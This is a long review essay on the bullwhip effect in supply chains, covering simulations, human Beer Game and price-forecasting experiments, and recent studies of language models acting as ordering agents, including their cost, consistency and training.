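Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the shared model suppresses the bullwhip effect, but they measured stocks and lost sales, not the variance of orders. Under their equations, a shared model still amplifies orders. If no firm runs out of stock and a retraining raises every firm's target by five units, the retailer orders five extra units. The second firm replaces those and adds five of its own, so it orders ten extra, and the fifth firm orders 25 extra. Sharing the model stops each firm from misreading the others' corrections, so orders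 grow steadily from firm to firm instead of explosively. The earlier four-firm calculation with shared sales data showed the same pattern.

*deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026) introduces open-source software for comparing forecasters and ordering rules, and tries it on a simulated chip industry. A distributor orders from an assembly plant, which orders from a foundry, which orders from a wafer supplier. Delivery takes 2 to 12 weeks and is slowest at the foundry. The table gives averages over 1,000 artificial demand histories. The bullwhip ratio compares the wafer supplier's orders with customer demand, and the other two columns are for the wafer supplier alone.

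| Distributor's forecaster | Bullwhip ratio, whole chain | Weeks without a backlog | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past demand | 427 | 80% | 1,743 |
| Ten-week moving average | 446 | 82% | 1,960 |
| Exponential smoothing, λ = 0.3 | 443 | 83% | 1,908 |
| DeepAR (neural network) | 428 | 80% | 1,718 |

The ratios differ by less than 5 percent, but this is little evidence about neural networks in supply chains, because only the distributor's forecaster changes from row to row. The other three firms always forecast from the last eight weeks of orders, and most of the amplification happens at those firms. DeepAR's small saving at the wafer supplier also came with worse service for customers. The distributor was free of backlogs in only 50 percent of weeks, compared with 70 to 80 percent with the other forecasters. Arief takes the results as support for judging forecasters by costs along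 the whole chain instead of by accuracy. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't include forecast errors, so it can't show whether the more accurate forecasters produced steadier orders.

The ordering rule made far more difference than the forecaster. When each firm closed only 30 percent of the gap between its stock and its target, the ratio fell from 427 to 16. The distributor then had a backlog almost all the time, and its cost rose from 293 to 2,377.

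Arief also replaces the artificial demand with 60 months of real chip sales, and the ratio rises from 429 to 66,076. He attributes the increase to booms, slumps and sudden breaks that the artificial demand lacks, and concludes that tests on artificial data may understate the risk by two orders of magnitude. This conclusion is hard to accept for real factories. A ratio of 66,076 means that the standard deviation of the wafer supplier's orders is about 257 times that of demand, in a model where no supplier runs out of capacity. The sales figures are chip makers' billings, which already reflect swings in their customers' orders. They are also monthly, while the chain's delays are in weeks, so mismatched periods may account for part of the increase.

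Another of Arief's results suggests caution about the large ratios. With a forecast that never changes, the distributor's ratio was 1.12 for one demand history but averaged 151 over 1,000 histories. Arief attributes this average to the poor fit of a single constant forecast to so many histories. But a constant forecast never moves the target, however poorly it fits, so orders should follow demand. A more likely cause is large orders at the start of each run, while stocks adjust to the target. For a single firm using a moving average, however, the software matches the formula of Chen and colleagues to within 0.14 percent.

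### Did lower error mean steadier orders?

*Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (Forouhesh, 2026) reports both errors and order variances. Forouhesh's method splits a product's sales into a smooth baseline and short spikes on promotion days, and forecasts each separately. The paper compares it with four established methods on the last 28 days of the M5 data: ARIMAX, a classical statistical model; LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees; and PatchTST, a neural network that does not use the promotion calendar. The table shows medians for 200 products. Absolute error is the sum of the daily errors divided by total sales, and the squared-error score gives more weight to large misses.

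| Method | Absolute error | Squared-error score | Forecast variance ÷ demand variance | Order variance ÷ demand variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Deconvolution | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 0.00 |
| ARIMAX | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.0016 | 0.53 |
| LightGBM | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| XGBoost | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| PatchTST | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.058 | 0.47 |

Methods with lower absolute error also made steadier forecasts. Among the four established methods, though, the more accurate ones did not produce steadier orders. PatchTST had the largest absolute error and the most variable forecasts of the four, but its orders were slightly steadier than the others'. The new method had the worst squared-error score in the table because its smooth forecasts missed the peaks in demand.

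Absolute error is also a poor way to judge forecasts for products like these, which sell in small numbers and on many days not at all. A forecast of zero every day would score exactly 1.00, better than every method in the table, and would have no variance, but a shop that followed it would soon run out of stock.

The ratios in the last column are not comparable with the bullwhip ratios for the order-up-to rule, under which a perfectly steady forecast gives 1. In this column, a ratio near zero means the simulated orders did not replace each day's sales.

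On data from the grocery chain Favorita, XGBoost had a lower absolute error than the new method (0.81 against 0.93), but its forecasts were less steady, with 5.5 times as much variance relative to demand. Forouhesh's cost estimates for 1,000 M5 products suggest that the new method needs much less safety stock but has roughly 2.9 times the stockout cost. By these estimates, the new method is cheaper overall only if holding a unit costs more than about 20 percent of what it costs to be a unit short. Forouhesh notes that grocers usually face a lower ratio.

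### Which simulations close the loop

The simulations differ in how much of the data a forecast can change.

| Simulation | What the forecast changes | Customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Kleywegt and colleagues | Recorded full-fare sales | Passengers switch tickets according to what is on offer |
| Pedregal and Trapero | Recorded sales | Fixed series |
| Kumar and Mouchtaki; van der Haar and colleagues | Nothing, since past stock levels are given | Fixed |
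| Ezaki and colleagues | Orders received by the next firm | Changes, but not in response to forecasts |
| Arief | Orders received by the next firm | Fixed series |
| Forouhesh | Simulated orders, which no forecaster learns from | Fixed series |

Customers themselves react only in the airline model. *BULL-ODE* (Naik, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks to predict one firm's stock and orders, and it also takes demand as given.

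None of these simulations models a chain of learning firms in which unmet demand goes unrecorded, though the chain of Ezaki and colleagues comes close. In their chain, a supplier can run out and leave the retailer short, but the retailer still learns from all customer demand, including what it could not meet. If it learned from sales instead, a shortage upstream would lower its forecast and its orders. Its suppliers would then hold less stock, making another shortage more likely.

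## Experiments with people who forecast and order

In laboratory experiments, people decide for themselves how to forecast and order, whereas the simulated firms follow rules that a researcher chose. The experiments can therefore show which rules people use and whether they notice when they are reacting to swings they caused.

### The Beer Game

Jay Forrester developed the Beer Game in the late 1950s to teach management students about supply chains. Four players sit along a board as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory of one brewery. Each week the retailer turns over a card showing how many cases customers want, and ships them from stock. The retailer then orders from the wholesaler, the wholesaler from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory, which can brew any amount. The retailer, wholesaler and distributor wait at least four weeks for the beer they order, and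 longer if their supplier has run out. The factory always waits three weeks.

A case in stock costs its owner 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The four players try to keep their total cost low without talking to each other. Each player knows their own stock, backlog and incoming orders and can see the others' stock on the board, but only the retailer sees what customers buy. Everyone starts with 12 cases, and four cases a week flow through the chain. In week 5 customers start buying eight cases a week, and they continue at that rate until the end.

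In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, Sterman (1987) started with 48 games played by students and executives and kept the 11 with reliable records. The best rule he could find by simulation would have cost a team $204, while the real teams' costs averaged $2,028.

| Stage | Largest weekly order | Variance of orders | Largest backlog | Cost | Benchmark cost |
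|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | – | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | 25 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | 46 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | 45 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | 23 | $380 | $54 |

The players ran out of beer one after another, starting with the retailer, and ordered more. When the beer came, they had far too much and slashed their orders. The factory's orders had 45 times the variance of customers' purchases, partly because those purchases changed only once. The games that Sterman discarded tended to have slightly larger swings, so the average team probably did even worse.

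Sterman fitted the following rule to each player's orders:

order = expected incoming order + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order),

or zero if the result is negative. Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. The expected order comes from exponential smoothing. The rule explains 71 percent of the variance in orders. In its cheapest version α and β are both 1 and the forecast never changes, so each player simply passes on the orders that come in. The real players had an average α of 0.26 and an average β of 0.34. They acted as though two thirds of the beer they had ordered did not exist.

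Sterman compares people who ignore goods already on order to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes. One factory player ignored goods on order completely and ordered about two thirds of the shortfall every week. Because brewing takes three weeks, the player ordered two thirds of the missing beer three times before any of it arrived, about twice what the factory needed. The distributor's orders had risen from 4 cases to 20, but the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases.

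Some overshoot in orders is unavoidable. When demand rises, stock falls until larger deliveries arrive, and a firm can rebuild it only by ordering more than it sells for a while. Many people miss this even when they work alone on paper. In a task that Sterman describes, a firm's sales rise from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week and its production takes four weeks to respond, so its stock falls by 4,000 units. Only 44 percent of 225 graduate students drew production rising above 11,000 to replace them. A firm can still avoid repeated booms and slumps by counting the goods it has on order, which lets it stop the extra orders in time.

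After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw what customers had bought. Most drew a wave with a peak of between 12 and 40 cases, and some didn't believe the real figures when they saw them. Many thought a better demand forecast would have improved their results. Most blamed customers for the wave, but the players had created much of it themselves. When a wholesaler runs out, the retailer is left short, and a retailer who forgets the goods already on order then orders again. In the Beer Game, a supplier's shortage can therefore increase the orders it receives, an effect that the classical bullwhip model leaves out.

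### Known demand and visible stock

Sterman's players had one good reason to revise their forecasts, because demand changed and nobody told them when or by how much. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed that reason by telling 44 business students, in 11 chains, that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. They left this written on the board throughout the game. Supply was unlimited, prices were constant and placing an order cost nothing, so none of the four causes that Lee and colleagues identified applied. The best policy was again to pass on every order unchanged.

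Orders still became more variable at 82 percent of the steps from one player to the next. All 44 students gave goods on order less weight than stock on hand, on average about an eighth as much. In an unpaid trial with 16 logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, the swings in orders grew less from stage to stage than they had among the students, but 15 of the 16 also underweighted goods on order.

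Croson and Donohue then let another 44 students see the stock of all four players on their screens. The table shows the average variance of orders in each group.

| Role | Stock hidden | Stock shown |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 |

The distributor's figure of 47.8 is doubtful because ratios elsewhere in the paper imply about 39, but the drop is large either way. Croson and Donohue take the variance of demand to be 5.33, which would be right if customers could buy fractions of a case. The demand sequence they used, which Katok and Hyndman (2023) reprint in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, has a variance of about 7. The retailer's bullwhip ratio with hidden stock was therefore about 1.5 instead of 2.

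Even when they could see the stock, 42 of the 44 students still gave too little weight to goods on order. Croson and Donohue think seeing the stock helped because distributors and factories could tell when it was running low downstream and prepare for the orders that would follow. They suggest that companies start by showing the factory what shops have in stock, since showing shops the factory's stock seems to matter less.

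The benefit of showing stock is less certain than the table suggests. Katok and Hyndman repeated the comparison with 260 students in Dallas, and a second team did so with 224 in Madison. With stock shown, the median player's order variance was 14 percent lower in Dallas and 36 percent lower in Madison, compared with 24 percent in the original data. Only the Madison difference was statistically significant (p = 0.048, against 0.221 in Dallas). The original result was borderline too, because the two-tailed p-value is 0.056, not the 0.028 that Croson and Donohue reported. All these tests also treat the four players in a chain as independent, although they react to one another's orders, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply. Showing stock probably steadies orders, but these experiments don't establish by how much.

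Players may also over-order because they don't trust their partners to order sensibly. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* reports a related set of experiments that tested this. The bullwhip effect shrank, but did not disappear, when players held more stock or when everyone learned the best policy. Neither change made players pay more attention to goods on order. Most still neglected these goods even when computers ran the other three stages by the best rule. Distrust therefore explains some of the amplification, but not the neglect of goods on order.

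### Ordering far more than one needs

In the rationing game, a shop can gain by exaggerating its order because it competes with other shops for scarce goods. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, looked for exaggeration where players could not gain from it. Each supplier in their Beer Game had only one customer, and the factory had no capacity limit. Consumers bought the same amount every week (four cases, according to an earlier draft, Dogan and Sterman's *When Less Leads to More*), and all the players knew it.

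Even so, 20 percent of participants hoarded significantly, raising their target stocks and their orders when deliveries faltered. According to an article from MIT Sloan, 22 percent placed orders more than 25 times customer demand, or over 100 cases when customers wanted four. Extreme orders also appeared in the replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment. With stock hidden, the average order variance in Dallas was 8,434, but the median was 20. Some of those players may have been careless rather than frightened, especially since some took part from home.

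Sterman and Dogan speculate that scarcity triggers an urge to hoard that emerged early in human evolution. Their experiment can't test that, but it suggests that allocating scarce goods by past sales, as Lee and colleagues recommend, may do little to stop people who place phantom orders even when they gain nothing by it.

A distributor whose customer suddenly asks for 20 cases instead of four has good reason to order more. *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* (Moritz, Narayanan and Parker, 2022) used three models of how people order to separate such sensible responses from irrational ones in laboratory data, then simulated the cost of the irrational ones. Irrational ordering by a wholesaler, distributor or factory mainly raised costs at that stage. Irrational ordering by the retailer raised costs more elsewhere in the chain, probably because every other stage has to respond to it.

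Moritz and colleagues conclude that upstream firms are better placed to make forecasting and replenishment decisions. Their cost figures support taking these decisions away from an erratic retailer. But the factory might not decide better, since Croson and Donohue's factory players also neglected goods on order.

### Practice and real managers

Most of these players were new to the game and played it only once. In two Beer Game experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, Fu and Gonzalez found that performance improved significantly with repeated practice. Beginners' high costs are therefore poor evidence of how well a buyer orders after ten years with the same products. They may be better evidence of how buyers respond to a new product or a sudden shortage, where experience helps less.

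Sterman himself doubts that managers forget what they have on order. He suggests that the problem in real markets is aggregation. Each developer knows about its own half-built offices but not about everyone else's, so developers as a group can fail to account for much of the supply under construction. This would fit industries with long delays and many competitors, such as construction and electronic components. The Beer Game doesn't test this explanation, because no two players compete at the same stage.

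The rules also exclude much of what firms do in practice. Players can't cancel orders, change suppliers, raise prices or agree on a plan. Customers wait for late beer instead of buying another brand, so stockouts don't censor the demand each player sees.

### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

A second line of experiments drops stocks and deliveries and keeps only the feedback. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, put 78 people, mostly economics students, into 13 groups of six at the University of Amsterdam. The journal version is *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). For 50 rounds, each participant forecast the next price, having seen past prices and their own forecasts but nobody else's. A computer then set the price from the group's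 average forecast. In six groups the feedback was negative:

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

In the other seven it was positive:

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The first equation represents a cobweb market, and the second a speculative asset, which people buy when they expect its price to rise. In both markets, a forecast of 60 leads to a price of 60, apart from the noise. The feedback coefficient b is about −0.95 in the cobweb market and +0.95 in the asset market. Participants earned more the closer their forecasts were to the actual price, and nothing if they were off by seven or more.

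Under the cobweb model, the market with negative feedback should be the unsteady one. Suppose there is no noise, and everyone first forecasts 50 and then always expects the last price. With negative feedback, the price goes to 69.5, 50.9 and 68.6. With positive feedback, it rises slowly through 50.5, 50.9 and 51.4. The distance from 60 shrinks by about 5 percent a round in both markets, but the price swings above and below 60 only with negative feedback.

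Real participants produced the opposite pattern. With negative feedback, prices jumped about for a few rounds and then stayed close to 60, in most groups well before the tenth round. With positive feedback, participants agreed almost at once, but usually on the wrong price. The price drifted slowly above and below 60, and in some groups it was unclear after 50 rounds whether it would ever settle.

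A shared forecasting error reduces earnings far more under negative feedback than under positive feedback. If everyone forecasts 70 under negative feedback, the price is 50.5 and nobody earns anything, so they have a strong reason to change their method. Under positive feedback, the same forecast leads to a price of 69.5, and everyone earns more than 99 percent of the maximum. Like the coat shop that stocks 60 coats and sells 60, the group sees almost no sign that anything is wrong.

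The forecasting methods that people switch to also work differently under negative and positive feedback. Moving a forecast halfway towards the latest price removes about 98 percent of the distance from 60 in one round if the feedback is negative, but only about 2 percent if it is positive. If everyone follows the trend by expecting the last price change to repeat, prices under positive feedback move in slow waves about 29 rounds long, each roughly half the size of the one before. Under negative feedback, the same method would soon more than double the distance from 60 every round, and people would quickly drop it.

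The cobweb model is wrong about these markets because it assumes growers never change their method. The convergence condition for retraining has the same limitation. It depends only on the size of b, so it is the same for both markets, but people adapt their method to the sign of b.

The contrast is good evidence because the design changes only the sign of the feedback. In earlier experiments by the same research group, participants forecast two periods ahead in the asset market but only one in the cobweb market, so the horizon could have caused the difference. However, the 2003 experiment tests only one strength of feedback, slightly below the threshold of 1, and its equations never change. Participants also earned money for accuracy and did not trade, so they lost nothing when a price fell back.

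### Language models as forecasters

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. They kept the groups of six, the 50 rounds, both price equations and most of the original instructions. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and how many rounds of its own earlier reasoning a model could reread. The models always saw the full record of prices.

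With at least three rounds of reasoning and a high temperature, the models reproduced the main contrast. Prices under negative feedback oscillated briefly and converged quickly, while prices under positive feedback approached 60 more slowly. The models' forecasting methods varied less than people's do. The human experiment had been in print for years and may have been in the models' training data, so the match is weaker evidence that they forecast as people do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the models in spring 2024, so the results describe systems that are now old.

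Newer language models differ in whether they produce bubbles. In the asset market studied in *Machine Spirits* (2026), GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept prices at or very near the fundamental value, the price that would hold without speculation. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight Chinese model, produced large speculative bubbles. In the markets with bubbles, few agents mentioned the fundamental value in their reasoning, and many extrapolated price rises at an increasing rate. To produce a bubble this way, a model must be able to extrapolate like this and also tend to do so. A model can therefore avoid bubbles either because it is too simple or because it recognises what the asset is worth. Qwen3-14B matched human behaviour more closely than the theory of rational expectations does, but people's bubbles generally took longer to inflate and burst much faster.

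## Experiments with language models running a supply chain

The language models in the price experiments only made forecasts. A model that plays the Beer Game also has to manage stock, backlogs and goods on order, and its orders become the next player's data. In experiments that Long and colleagues published in May 2026, copies of one language model filled all four roles. Each week, every copy received a prompt listing its stock, its backlog, its customer's latest order, its own last order and its last delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. Costs and customer demand were the same as in Sterman's games.

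### The same game thirty times

Three models played the 25-week game 30 times each. GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight model from Meta, and Qwen-3 4B is an open-weight model with only about four billion parameters.

| Model | Mean cost | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
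| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |

The human benchmark came from 12 teams at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students. Seven teams played for 25 weeks. Long and colleagues left out one whose cost was almost 80,000 and report an average of 6,739 for the other six, though the six costs they list average 6,239. Two teams with very high costs account for most of that average. The median is about 3,530, which is less than the mean cost of GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. The best team did as well as Qwen-3 4B did on average. Qwen-3 4B therefore beat most of the students, while the other two models may have done no better than a typical team.

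The paper's headline figure, a cost 80 percent below the students', comes from a 20-week version in which the agents also had a budget cap and saw what customers bought. Long and colleagues attribute it to Qwen-3 4B, but they list it under an older model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, in their detailed results.

### Orders that differ when demand does not

Customers bought the same amounts in every run, so the differences between runs came from the models, which generate their answers partly at random. To measure them, Long and colleagues take one player's order in one week, such as the factory's in week 15, and calculate its variance across the 30 runs. Agent bullwhip is the growth of this variance from one player to the next one upstream, or from one week to the next for the same player. The bullwhip ratio compares weeks within a single run, so a model that produced the same large swings every time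 would have a high bullwhip ratio but no agent bullwhip.

Qwen-3 4B was the steadiest of the three models, but the differences between its runs still grew up the supply chain and, for each player, over time. In week 15, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a lot. The differences grew over time because an odd order in week 5, for example, leaves a player with unusual stock a few weeks later, and the model then reacts to that stock. A few months earlier, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had told managers in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2026) that systems using the newest reasoning models overcame the bullwhip effect. That claim looks premature given how much the orders varied across repeated runs.

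If demand varies too, the variance of an order has two parts:

variance of an order = part due to demand + part due to the agents' decisions.

The demand part is the variance between the average orders on different demand paths. The decision part is the variance between runs on the same path, averaged over all paths. Suppose demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. The factory is equally likely to order 8 or 12 cases when demand is weak, and 16 or 24 when it is strong. The average orders are 10 and 20, so the demand part is 25. The variances around those averages are 4 and 16, so the decision part is 10 and the total is 35. Long and colleagues call the growth of the demand part along the chain "demand bullwhip" and the growth of the decision part "decision bullwhip".

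To isolate the effect of the players' decisions, the researchers ran games in which customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the players could react only to one another. Orders still differed between runs. The differences were small at the retailer and grew further upstream and in later weeks.

They also calculate how such errors grow if every firm follows the order-up-to rule but its target contains a fresh random error, with variance σ², each week. If the retailer's target is one case too high this week and right the next, it orders one case too many and then one too few. The errors therefore add 2σ² to the variance of its orders. Each firm upstream amplifies these swings as it would amplify swings in demand, and adds errors of its own. With the factor of 2.6 per firm from the earlier four-firm example, the decision part at the factory is at least

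2σ² × (1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³) ≈ 56σ²,

or 28 times the retailer's. If the firms hardly ever revised their forecasts, the factor would be close to 1 and swings in demand would barely grow. The decision part at the factory would still be about 8σ², because four firms had each added their own errors. Language models don't follow this rule, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, so the calculation shows why errors accumulate but can't predict their size.

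A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the runs did not become more alike. They attribute this to the models having no stable ordering policy, so that extra answers repeat the same faulty reasoning. This explanation is incomplete, because a player who made the same mistake every time would produce 30 identical runs, so some randomness must remain after the vote. If a model has a 51 percent chance of ordering 8 cases and a 49 percent chance of ordering 12, a vote among 100 answers still picks 12 in about four runs out of ten, and the rest of the chain amplifies the difference.

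### Caps and training

The simplest remedy was a budget cap, which limited each agent's spending over the whole game to twice the total that customers would buy. In the 20-week game, the cap lowered costs by 3 to 41 percent, depending on the model. Long and colleagues also compared the cap with two kinds of training for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game.

| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Most expensive run |
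|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With budget cap | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| One model trained on all four roles | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |
| Four models, each trained on its own role | Higher than as released | – | – |

The cap steadied costs as much as the better training did, but setting it required knowing future demand, which a firm wouldn't. Customers buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, and the cap in effect allows each agent 368. A firm that expected sales to stay at four cases a week would have set the cap at 200, leaving hardly any room to rebuild its stock after demand doubled. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a cap can be too tight or too loose when demand is uncertain, but they don't report a test with a wrong estimate of demand.

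The training uses reinforcement learning. The model plays a group of games, and the training program compares each decision with those the same role made in the same week of the other games. The program then makes decisions that led to lower costs more likely and the others less likely. In the pooled version, one model learns from all four roles, and a copy of it then plays each role with only that role's information.

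The coat shop learned from retraining only that its forecasts came true, whereas these agents learn what their orders cost over the following weeks, including the effects of other players' reactions. The method depends on customers waiting for late beer, as they do in the Beer Game, because every shortage is then recorded as a cost. A shop with censored demand would first have to estimate how many sales it had lost.

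The training games used random demand that averaged between 5 and 20 cases a week, and the test used the classic jump from four to eight. It is encouraging that the training carried over to a pattern the model hadn't practised, but the test included only that pattern. Long and colleagues also point out that no order exceeded 100 cases after training, which is a modest achievement because 100 is still far more than the eight cases customers wanted.

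### Whose costs did the training count?

Long and colleagues argue that separate training failed to coordinate the chain because each model learned only to lower its own role's cost. They recommend pooled training for firms that have cost data for the whole chain.

However, the pooled training behind the results in the table also rewarded each agent for its own cost. Long and colleagues tried four rewards, based on either the whole chain's cost or the agent's own, and counted over either the entire game or only the weeks from the decision onwards. They report results for the version that worked best, which used the agent's own cost from the week of the decision onwards. A retailer that saved itself money by ordering erratically would have earned the same reward under pooled training as under separate training.

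The main difference was therefore whether one model learned from all four roles or a separate model learned from each. A shared model gets four times as many training decisions from each game. It also becomes steadier in all four roles at once, whereas a model trained only as the factory has to adapt to three others that keep changing, much like the firms that retrain on one another's data. Either effect could explain the gap. Training four separate models on the chain's total cost would help show which one does, but Long and colleagues report no such test.

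This would be fairly good news for firms if it held up. Companies in a supply chain are unlikely to put the chain's profit ahead of their own, but they might agree to pool records of what each saw, ordered and paid. Suppliers and customers who bargain over prices still have reasons to keep those records private.

### What agents gain from seeing more

Researchers had tried language models in this role before. *InvAgent* (Quan and Liu, 2024) gave inventory decisions to a group of agents without training them for the task, and in *Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (2025), Boussioux, Chen and colleagues worked on better prompts for the Beer Game. In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024), Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues used two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, as agents that could talk to their neighbours in a chain of three firms. When agents shared information, a measure of the bullwhip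 effect fell below 1, which Jannelli and colleagues consider negligible. When neighbours also negotiated over each order, it fell by a further third with Flash and two thirds with Pro. However, an ordering formula without a language model also brought the measure below 1, and the researchers didn't examine how much results differ between repeated runs.

Long and colleagues used a central agent that could see the whole chain and passed selected data to the players. When it shared that week's customer demand, costs in the 20-week game fell for every model, by 7 percent for the Qwen model, 18 percent for GPT-5 mini, 25 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 38 percent for the older GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility increased GPT-4o mini's saving to 69 percent, but the stronger models did worse than they had with current demand alone. Data on stock and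 goods on order helped little and often made the swings larger.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. If GPT-5 mini's costs varied as much in the 20-week game as in the longer one, an average over 30 runs would have a standard error of about 8 percent, so a fall of 18 percent is not conclusive. The same caution applies to a test in which Long and colleagues reworded the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. They call the effect on advanced models negligible, but in their detailed results GPT-5 mini's cost rose by 22 percent and the Qwen model's by 70 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 15 percent.

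In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from sharing stock data. They put language models in all four roles of Croson and Donohue's experiment, in which players know the distribution of demand, and ran each setting 32 times, with 20 weeks per run. In the table, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are the stronger reasoners, and the student figures come from the two replications of the human experiment.

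| Players | Median order variance, stock hidden | Stock shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Students, Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Students, Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The models' orders grew more variable upstream even though demand was known, and, like the students, the models gave too little weight to goods on order. They placed far fewer extreme orders than the students in Dallas. Even with stock hidden, no model's mean variance was above 58.

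The prompts make it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from sharing stock data. Agents that saw only their own stock were told to decide solely on that basis, while agents that saw everyone's stock were also told to make "globally optimal decisions". That instruction alone might have steadied their orders, and the difference in prompts could be one reason Jiang and colleagues disagree with Long and colleagues about the value of stock data.

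Jiang and colleagues also replaced one weaker agent in a chain with a stronger one. When agents couldn't see one another's stock, a stronger wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered its own cost but raised the cost of the whole chain. A stronger retailer brought moderate gains, which fits Moritz and colleagues' finding that a retailer's irrational orders mostly raise costs elsewhere. A company that upgrades its ordering agent may therefore leave its suppliers and customers worse off. Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as self-interested, but each agent's prompt was to minimise cost and didn't mention the rest of the chain, so the agents may simply have been following instructions.

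### Tests with models from late 2026

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Two studies from November 2026 used newer models and produced very different results on order swings.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, all set to low reasoning effort. Demand followed the same known distribution, but per day. The prompts told the agents to minimise the whole chain's cost and did not mention the Beer Game. In normal weather, the average bullwhip ratio was below 1 for every model at every stage.

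*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, in a different four-firm game with limits on cash, trucks and production. The average bullwhip ratio ranged from 7 to 25 for the retailer and from 13 to 179 for the supplier at the top of the chain. Without disruptions, a textbook order-up-to rule with a smoothed forecast also amplified demand, by about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier.

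Much of the amplification in Amar's game came from batching. One GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although ordering every period would have cost nothing extra. These orders have a variance of about 91. Customers bought 12 units a period, give or take 3, so the variance of demand was at most about 9, and the ratio of order variance to demand variance was at least 10. The models in Joo and colleagues' experiment are larger, but their task was also easier, since they knew the distribution of demand and could have kept the ratio at 1 by passing on every order unchanged.

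Amar's reruns are good evidence that newer models can be as inconsistent as the ones Long and colleagues used. She played the same games with GPT-6 Luna twice, using the same demand and the same fire at the supplier's plant. In one game the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. In another the factory's ratio went from 7 to 113. Each setting had three demand paths. In one round of games the factory's swings were about six times as large with the fire as without it, and in the other round the fire made little difference.

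Amar also found that her own software created false swings in orders. When a model failed to return a usable answer, the game recorded an order of zero. In the first round this happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions, mostly because the model hit its output limit, and the zeros made its ordering look erratic. The GPT-6 Luna games that changed so much when rerun had no failed calls in either round, so this error can't explain those changes.

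Joo and colleagues drew each decision only once, so their results can't show agent bullwhip. They do compare the models with ordering rules, a comparison that can't be made with Long and colleagues' student benchmark. The table gives average costs over ten demand paths. A regression estimates the weight each player gives to goods on order relative to its stock. The last column shows how much a typhoon warning changed expected costs.

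| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Weight on goods on order | Change in cost from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | 100% | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 69–90% | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 47–80% | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 52–84% | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 27% at most | +169 |
| Rule fitted to Sterman's players | 1,284 | 34% | −6 |

In normal weather, all four models did better than the rule fitted to human players but worse than a simple formula. Their steady orders did not keep costs low, mainly because the two Claude models held more stock than they needed.

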